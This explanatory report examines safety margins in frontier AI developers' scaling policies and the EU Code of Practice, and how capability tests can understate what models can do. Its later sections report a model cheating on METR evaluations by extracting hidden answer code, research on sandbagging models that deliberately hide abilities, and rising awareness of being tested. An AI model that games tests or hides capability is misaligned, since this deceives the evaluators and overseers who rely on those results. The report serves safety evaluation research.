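After the 2024 changes, which were due to measurement, Anthropic next rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of competition. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

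Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop work on a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, it has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safety measures, and it must match them. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it is not required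 to.

Neither condition depends on the distance between a model's capabilities and a danger threshold. Even if a model had no margin, whether Anthropic had to delay it would depend on what other companies were doing.

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the capabilities of its models, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains, and explains why the benefits justify that risk. A report can describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed.

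Effective compute still appears in a footnote, as part of the definition of the threshold for automated AI research. In Anthropic's example, normal progress is a threefold increase in computation and a threefold gain in efficiency, which together multiply effective compute by nine in a year. If AI doubled the rate of progress, effective compute would grow 81-fold. These illustrative numbers show how much it could grow between reports. Over six months, it would grow threefold at the normal rate and ninefold at the doubled rate, which is more than the old buffer.

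The definition of that threshold has changed several times. In February 2026, it was the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, the company excluded cases where AI tools speed up the work but overall progress stays constant because other factors slow it down. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

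A company may also meet the threshold before a test can detect it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what current models had done. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models had crossed their early warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low.

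### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, also tied testing to effective compute. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an "adequate" safety buffer to cover the time between tests, but didn't say how large it would be. With tests that far apart, a buffer the size of Anthropic's would have covered only the growth between tests, leaving no room for other errors.

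The later versions drop these figures. In the 2026 version, the alert threshold provides the buffer for growth. The size of this buffer depends on how fast Google DeepMind thinks its models are improving and when it plans to test again, and the framework specifies neither. Unlike a fixed sixfold schedule, a flexible alert can keep up with faster progress, but outsiders have no figure to check it against.

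OpenAI started with the shortest testing interval. In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, it planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It set no safety buffer. If it had adopted a sixfold buffer, a factor of three would have remained in the worst case, twice as much as under Anthropic's schedule.

The 2025 framework ties assessments to events instead. OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release and any agent that substantially advances what its systems can do, including important agents it uses only internally. It also reassesses existing models if their conditions of use change significantly. OpenAI sets no distance between its indicative thresholds and the declared thresholds. Its main protection against error is to test models at their strongest, which reduces how much capability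 the tests miss but leaves no margin for later growth.

OpenAI's policy also lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. As in Anthropic's later policy, the required protection therefore depends partly on what rivals do.

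### The European safety margin

The most complete written definition of a margin comes from the EU. Its AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they meet those duties.

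Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a developer first divides each major risk into tiers, which are a kind of declared threshold. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and at least one must be one the current model has not reached. The developer then explains why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and applies them with a safety margin.

The margin must suit the risk and account for several sources of error. One is a change in the risk itself, such as a gain in capability after the assessment, which is the growth term in the sum. Another is the limits of the assessment. The Code's examples are under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. The developer must also allow for safeguards failing because somebody bypasses, disables or subverts them. The sum does not include these failures because it covers only capability. A developer that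 relies on safeguards needs a margin for them too, because the safety of a model above the danger threshold depends on them.

An AI developer could measure historical accuracy, one of the items on the list, by recording what it expects from each model and comparing that with the test results and with what users later get the model to do. The JASON reviewers had a similar idea when they proposed counting how often nuclear tests had surprised their planners. If capabilities had turned out twice as high as predicted in one case out of five, a buffer of one doubling for this error would be too small about a fifth of the time or less. Anthropic promised in 2023 to make internal forecasts before each training run, so at least one company should have had the material for such a record.

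None of the Code's examples covers the possibility that the tier itself is set in the wrong place. A developer could count this possibility as a limit of its assessment, but it could also leave it out and still address every example. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or what unit to measure it in.

Developers must describe their margins in a model report, along with the conditions under which their reasoning would no longer hold. They update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public is entitled only to summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so a margin can be reported to the AI Office without being made public.

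Published company reports mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic introduced its risk reports as documents that "quantify risk", but the main claims about misaligned models in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are that strong covert capabilities are "unlikely", that one kind of harm is "low" and that another is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These claims may be well supported, but readers cannot use them to calculate how much margin remains. The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, which a buffer based on smooth growth would not cover.

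Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign still has to meet the AI Act's duties and show by other means that it does. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore reject a poor justification for a margin, but it can't point to a minimum figure that the developer missed.

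### A line halfway to the expert

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, came closer to giving a figure in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They recommended that developers set their thresholds well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway to it. Expert level is a convenient reference point because testers can measure it by giving people the same tasks. Using it also means developers don't first have to find out exactly how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe.

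However, the size of this margin depends on the scale. Suppose novices can manage tasks of one hour and experts tasks of 16 hours. The midpoint in hours is 8.5, less than one doubling below the expert level, while the midpoint in doublings is four hours, two doublings below. If a model's task length doubled every four months, a line at 8.5 hours would give under four months of warning and a line at four hours would give eight. On a test scored in percentages, setting the line halfway might give more or less warning, depending on how quickly scores rise near the top.

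The danger threshold may also be below expert level, because a model somewhat worse than an expert could be dangerous if it is cheap, fast and available to thousands of people. In that case the halfway line could leave little or no margin. The rule still has an advantage over "sufficiently far", because anyone with the test results and the human scores can check whether a model has crossed the line.

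### The case for a number

| Document | Unit | Size of margin | Interval | What the margin covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Effective compute | Factor of 6 | Tests every 4x and every 3 months | Growth between and during tests |
| Anthropic, version 2.1 (2025) | Effective compute, for the interval only | "Sufficiently" far below | Tests every 4x or 6 months | Later elicitation gains, including after theft |
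| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | None | None stated | Risk reports every 3–6 months | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind (2024) | Effective compute, for the interval only | "Adequate" | Tests every 6x and every 3 months | Growth between tests |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | Test results | No figure | Not fixed | Growth until the next full assessment |
| OpenAI (2023) | Effective compute, for the interval only | None stated | Tests every 2x or after a breakthrough | Not specified |
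| OpenAI (2025) | Test results | None stated | Tied to releases and major changes | Not specified |
| EU Code (2025) | Chosen by the developer | "Appropriate" | Report updates at least every 6 months for top models | Later gains, assessment errors, failed safeguards |
| Berkeley (2025) | Distance to expert level | For example, half | None | Uncertainty about the risk |

All three companies once measured the interval between tests in effective compute, but have since stopped. Anthropic's reasons are the best documented. Its concern about measurement is serious, because a factor that nobody can verify may give false confidence. A strict deadline can also lead to hasty tests that miss more problems than they find. And because methods change, a rule about training computation may overlook a model that improves by using more computation when it answers.

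But a fixed number is useful even if it is wrong, because outsiders can compare it with what the company did. This is how they could learn that Anthropic had been three days late, and that one set of tests had never established the buffer. No one could find a comparable lapse in a promise to stay "sufficiently" far away. People can also object to a number in advance. In 2023, anyone could have calculated that the fourfold interval left only a factor of 1.5.

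Poor measurement is also not, by itself, a reason to have no buffer. In weapons work, Raboin advised overestimating poorly known uncertainties and building in a larger margin. Anthropic could have done the equivalent by replacing six with a larger number and publishing its reasoning. However, a lower trigger sets off more false alarms and makes the developer pay for safeguards sooner than it may need them, which could be a serious disadvantage for a company in a race.

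Even a developer that measures its margin perfectly may decide that stopping alone is pointless, so a better buffer would not solve the problem of competition. GovAI considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits the company with admitting its position in advance, but thinks it broke promises that people had relied on and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. Developers have little reason to hold back in response to a competitor's buffer if the competitor can remove it.

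## Experiments on how far tests understate capability

Anthropic's 2023 scheme could leave a factor of 1.5 to cover every error except growth between tests. Whether that was enough depends largely on hidden capability, the term *H* in the sum. Researchers can measure parts of *H* by testing the same model twice, once with the usual methods and once with better methods, more computing time or a little extra training.

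### Improvements added after training

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, collected published results on techniques that developers add to a finished model. Examples include teaching it to use a web browser, prompting it to reason step by step, and generating many answers and picking the best. The original papers had measured these techniques on different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted the results to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

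gain = *C*′ / *C*

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C*′ is the computation a model without the technique would need to match the improved one. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a second model trained to check solutions chose among them. The pair beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no checker. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times as much computation, so *C*′ was more than about 26 times *C*.

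Most of the techniques were worth more than a factor of 5 (2.3 doublings), and some more than a factor of 20 (4.3 doublings). Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training, though some techniques made each answer at least 100 times more expensive.

A safety margin of 1.5 times is far too small to absorb a fivefold error. In the worst case under Anthropic's scheme, a model reached 396 units of effective compute just before its next test, with the declared threshold at 600. If the previous test had missed a fivefold gain, the model would have been at 1,980 units, more than three times the threshold. Even a model that had just scored 99 units would have been at 495, so one missed technique could use up nearly the whole sixfold buffer.

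The comparison applies only to techniques that testers leave out. Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out step-by-step reasoning, which Davidson and colleagues estimated to be worth more than a factor of 9 on many benchmarks. They thought this estimate was too high because the large model in the comparison was trained on too little data for its size. Estimates from another set of models were much lower.

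The estimates also vary widely between tests. Fine-tuning one model on carefully cleaned scientific papers improved its score on an easier maths benchmark about as much as using 5 times the training computation would have. On a harder benchmark, the same formula gave a factor of 1,700. Davidson and colleagues found some of these results implausible. An estimate can be very large because extra training computation hardly helps on that benchmark. The inventors of a technique may also choose benchmarks on which it does well, and the combined gain from two techniques is probably smaller than the product of their separate gains.

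The review is good evidence that testers can miss several doublings, but it does not give a value of *H* for any particular danger. It also undermines the assumption behind the sum that elicitation improves weak and strong models by the same factor, because larger models often gained more from a technique and small ones sometimes couldn't use it at all.

### More computing time

Models now commonly reason at length before answering, so a test result depends heavily on how much computation the tester allows. Testers usually set this limit in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied the effect of raising the limit.

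*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular each gave models some of their private hacking exercises. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8 percent of its tasks only when given more than 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. An average run at the limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60, so an attacker could easily afford the extra computation.

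AISI's *More compute, more capability* converts such gains into time horizons, here the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, a factor of 7, or 2.8 doublings. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. AISI found that models need more computation for tasks that would take a skilled person longer, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

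For cyberattacks, the most usable estimate of hidden capability in this work is 2.8 doublings of task length, at least for a tester who stops at 2.5 million tokens. Because the unit is task length, a developer can't add this estimate directly to figures measured in effective compute. It is also partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set, as the institute described it in May 2026, would take a person only 12 hours.

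Other kinds of task respond very differently to a higher token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model made ten long attempts at every task. In half of these attempts, the model received feedback on whether each submitted answer was right. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token limit.

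| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit | Raised to | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
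| HealthBench | Medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 (on its own scale) |

Computation still matters on the two software benchmarks, even though their gains were small. Their usual limits were already high, and going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25 percent, according to AISI. On HealthBench, by contrast, models gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens. The mathematics result is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems.

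Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores on all five benchmarks, by between 6 and 17 points. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 if it did not. Someone attacking a computer often gets this kind of feedback, since an attack either works or fails. AISI suspects that extra computation helps less where feedback is slow or noisy, as it probably is in much laboratory work in biology. The scoring was also generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, while a real user may not know which answer to trust.

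Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A test that keeps the same token limit can therefore miss more capability each year.

### Evidence that the gap is sometimes small

METR has found less hidden capability in its own tests, which mostly involve software. In February, METR (2026) checked whether its simple supporting software was holding models back. It retested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 with Claude Code and Codex, the programming products that the two companies had built for their own models. Neither product made a statistically significant difference. METR also raised Opus 4.5's token limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the estimated time horizon barely changed.

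*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a substantially larger token budget hardly improved one model's success rate on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, even though the model had run out of tokens in about 81 percent of its failed attempts. It may have been stuck long before it ran out.

These results don't contradict AISI's, because the models, tasks and starting budgets were different. But they mean a developer can't assume the factor of 7 applies to another danger. It has to run its own model at several budgets and see whether the score levels off. If it does, the developer can estimate how much a lower budget understated the score, at least for that test setup. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the result is only a lower bound on the model's capability. On AISI's hacking exercises, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues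 compared were still improving at 50 million tokens.

### Statistical error

Some errors would remain even if testers brought out everything a model could do. METR estimates time horizons from about 230 tasks, and models the chance of success as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs for the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

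In March, METR (2026) published estimates of the main errors in this method. The choice of tasks often changes the estimated horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50 percent horizon of recent models by up to 35 percent. Correcting for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans might lower it by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

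Because of how the curve is fitted, better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours but failed a few very short tasks. When METR's analyst recalculated the estimate as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, it fell to 9 hours, although these results were strictly better. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50 percent success at a much longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate to about 7 hours.

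Most of these corrections lower the 50 percent horizon, so ignoring them makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer error for a safety margin. But many of them also raise the 80 percent horizon, in some cases doubling it. A developer that uses the 80 percent horizon because a real attack needs a reliable model could therefore underestimate the danger by ignoring them.

Testers can at least measure and reduce statistical error. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, which is almost one doubling less uncertainty. However, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the length of the rest.

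### When a model has nearly exhausted a test

Adding tasks helps testers locate a model's limit only if some of the tasks are too hard for it, because they find the limit by seeing where the model starts to fail. Suppose a model attempts five very long tasks once each and passes them all. A model with a true success rate of 55 percent would do that about one time in 20, so the result mainly rules out success rates below 55 percent. It doesn't show whether the model would start to fail on tasks twice as long or twenty times as long.

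METR's interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a range of 2.7 doublings. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper end of such an interval depends mostly on the assumed shape of the fitted curve. Yet the upper end is what matters for a safety margin, because it is the highest capability the evidence allows.

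AISI had the same problem in May, when it found that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of its longest hacking tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. This left the upper end of their time horizons very uncertain. AISI said, in remarks quoted by ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, that with a higher limit success rates are "so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate". It therefore kept the limit, although it knew that this understated what the models could do.

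### How to score a model that cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three scoring rules.

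| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than 4.5 doublings. Running the same tests more often would not narrow this gap, because the disagreement is about how to interpret the attempts. When a model steals an answer, the attempt doesn't show whether it could have done the task. If the danger is a cyberattack, finding a hidden weakness in the test is also close to the ability being tested.

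METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI shared, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It therefore did not believe the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This judgement may well be right, but it does not come from the test METR had set out to run.

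### Models that hold back

A model may also score badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To study this, they train models to hide an ability. In the usual set-up, the model performs poorly unless the prompt contains a password, so researchers can measure how much it is hiding by comparing its scores with and without the password.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned this into a contest between two teams. The red team prepared five models. Two hid an ability, and three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had 160 hours of working time to find the ones hiding an ability. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal workings, but it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the models hiding an ability and wrongly flagged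 all three harmless ones.

The blue team then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. It found the model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, because training sometimes improved the harmless models too. Training worked much better for removing the underperformance than for detecting it. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out the full performance of every underperforming model.

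When calculating the sum, recovering the ability matters more than knowing why the model hid it. If a harmless model improves after one demonstration, a capable user could probably have achieved the same improvement, so it belongs in *H* anyway.

A model must be able to recognise tests to hold back only during them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one OpenAI training run. METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither finding shows how much capability is hidden, because a model that recognises a test may still do its best. But they suggest that one condition for sandbagging is becoming more common as training continues.

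### Why repeated tests don't remove this error

Averaging 100 independent runs shrinks the random error to a tenth of its original size, because random errors partly cancel out. But if a model hides one doubling of capability in every run, the average still understates its capability by one doubling. Setting the token limit too low or not knowing about a technique also lowers the score in a way that averaging doesn't correct.

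This also affects how a developer should combine its errors. Raboin's formula for combining a warhead's uncertainties allows for the chance that some will cancel. With two doublings of hidden capability and one of random error, it gives a total of 2.2 doublings. But hidden capability never cancels the random error, so a cautious developer has to subtract it in full, for a total of three doublings.

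The error may also grow as models improve. Larger models often gain more from added techniques, and newer ones use extra computation better. More capable models should also be better at noticing tests and at imitating weaker models convincingly. A buffer large enough for one generation could therefore be too small for the next, even with the same tests.

### How far fine-tuning can limit the error

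Testers can fine-tune a model on good answers, so that it learns to do the task whether or not it was holding back. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this as the most widely adopted way to recover hidden ability.

Experiments with planted abilities give strong evidence that hidden performance can be recovered. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover it, even when they came from a restricted subject area. Reinforcement learning, which only requires someone to judge the model's answers, often worked too but was less reliable. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the hidden performance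 in eleven models by changing their internal activity directly, about as much as fine-tuning recovers. If a developer could count on recovering 94 percent, this part of *H* would be small.

These experiments can't yet show how far tests understate a real model's capability, because the researchers knew how much ability was hidden. With a real model, a tester who raises the score from 40 to 60 percent has no password that unlocks its full ability, and so can't tell whether the true figure is 62 or 90 percent. Taylor and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than those of a model that underperforms because of its own goals, especially if that model adapts to resist. Le and colleagues found that the internal mechanisms behind sandbagging differed depending on whether researchers had induced it with prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.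 A method that works on one kind of induced sandbagging may therefore fail on sandbagging that arises by itself.

Fine-tuning also needs correct examples of the right task. In the contest, training models on tasks where they were not holding back did not remove their underperformance on the others. The contest's tasks had clear right answers, so correct examples were easy to produce. For an attack that would take experts weeks, or a step in making a weapon, a correct example may be slow, expensive or dangerous to create. Fine-tuning on an easier substitute might leave the dangerous ability hidden.

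Developers are in the best position to run these experiments because they control the model's weights. Outside testers often depend on what a developer tells them. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied on its own results, the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's assertions about how OpenAI had trained the model and brought out its abilities.

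## How much capability grows between assessments

A test result describes one version of a model at one moment, and the developer has to rely on it until the next assessment. *G*, the growth in capability over that period, is easier to estimate than hidden capability, because researchers can plot the scores of past models against their release dates. The difficulty is deciding which part of that record to extrapolate.

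### From a growth rate to a buffer

If capability doubles at regular intervals, then

growth factor = 2^(interval / doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, a developer that tests every four months needs a margin of a factor of 2 to cover growth alone. *G*, counted in doublings, is the interval between tests divided by the doubling time.

The EU Code requires report updates at least every six months for the most capable models. The table shows how much time horizons would grow in that period at four published rates. METR calculated three of them in January 2026 for the 50 percent horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* derived the four-month rate by fitting METR's data on the 80 percent horizon.

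| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in six months | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Late 2024 to spring 2026 | 4 months | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.1 | 4.1 |

METR's slowest and fastest rates differ only in where the fit begins, but the fastest requires more than twice the buffer of the slowest. A cautious developer would plan for the fastest rate it can't rule out. The long series includes more models, but METR had not retested those from before 2023 and had to use estimates from its older set of tasks. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers had found the same seven-month doubling in the original paper and suspected that progress had sped up in 2024. The series since 2024 is closer to present conditions, but METR gives no confidence interval for it. For the series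 since 2023, the confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means growth by a factor of 2.2 to 3.3 in six months.

The measured growth rate depends on the tasks as well as the dates. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. The capability estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper.

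In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty term had flattened every model's success curve, which tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. Removing it cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The correction has little effect on estimated growth. If the last model in a two-year series lost the full 20 percent and the first lost nothing, a doubling time of 89 days would become about 93, and growth over six months would fall from 4.1 to 3.9 times. The correction matters more for *M*, the measured capability, because a 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling.

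A pseudonymous re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found a similar pattern when it allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias the re-analysis did not test.

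Doublings of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so a trend fitted to data that includes those years may overstate later growth. METR's estimates rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling about every 113 days, or about tripling every six months.

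### Why a general index can miss one danger

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam describes a steady rise in the index over several years. The index shows exponential growth as a straight line, so a steady rise in points corresponds to a steady doubling time. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points equal about one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At that rate, a doubling every four months would add 15 points a year, and a six-month buffer would equal 7.5 points.

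A buffer of this kind could fail in a single dangerous domain. Suppose an index averages ten subjects equally, and a model improves by three doublings in hacking but not at all in the other nine. The index rises by only 0.3 doublings, so the developer would see no reason for alarm, even though the model can now handle hacking tasks eight times as long. Epoch's index is not a simple average of subjects, but any general score can hide a gain in one of them.

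In November 2025, AISI estimated from its tests that AI hacking skill was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. To cover six months of growth, a developer would have had to allow for a factor of 1.7 under the first estimate and 2.4 under the second. The February estimate did not depend on one unusual model, since leaving out any single model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

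Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not say whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend, partly because the models had nearly exhausted its longest tasks. By May, even the 4.7-month rate was too slow to explain the best results.

A high general score can also overstate what a model can do in a particular job. Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR tests of skills relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*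 (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When models designed new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

A developer therefore needs a separate growth rate for each danger. None of these series measures how much a model helps with biological weapons, so for that danger the developer would have to build its own series or borrow a rate from another field.

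### Growth on real work

Naam mainly objects that benchmarks exaggerate both the level and the growth of AI capability. He estimates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real research tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or nine minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The task lengths extrapolated from Epoch's index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, which is more than five doublings.

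If a benchmark exaggerates capability by a constant factor, the exaggeration cancels out when a developer measures both the model and the danger threshold on that benchmark, because both shift by the same number of doublings. It doesn't cancel out if the developer defines the threshold in terms of real work, or if the exaggeration grows over time, as Naam thinks it does.

*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's success curve to the midpoints of those ranges gives a rough 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, which is close to the benchmark rates.

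At 80 percent success, the same fit gives a horizon that rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This extrapolates well beyond OpenAI's four figures, but it agrees with Naam's estimate and suggests why he sees slow progress. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The slower rate may be the relevant one for a danger that requires a model to work reliably without supervision. The 50 percent horizon, which grew about 2.3 times in six months, is more relevant to an attacker who can make many attempts and keep the one that works.

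### How past forecasts turned out

A growth rate used to set a buffer is a forecast, and its past errors indicate how much extra room the buffer needs. METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, predicts that capability will grow 2.4 times over nine months. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that it had actually grown about six times in the nine months since its paper. That is 2.6 doublings instead of 1.3, so a buffer based on the trend would have covered only half the doublings.

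Individual forecasters have been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 scored about 2.3 hours that month. The later change of tasks raised GPT-5's estimate to 3.6 hours, which reduced the gap from the eight-hour figure from 1.8 to 1.2 doublings.

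In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed a forecast she had made in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. If horizons had grown smoothly toward 24 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 6.7 hours when it came out in February, but METR estimated 12 hours.

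| Forecast | Expected | Measured | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
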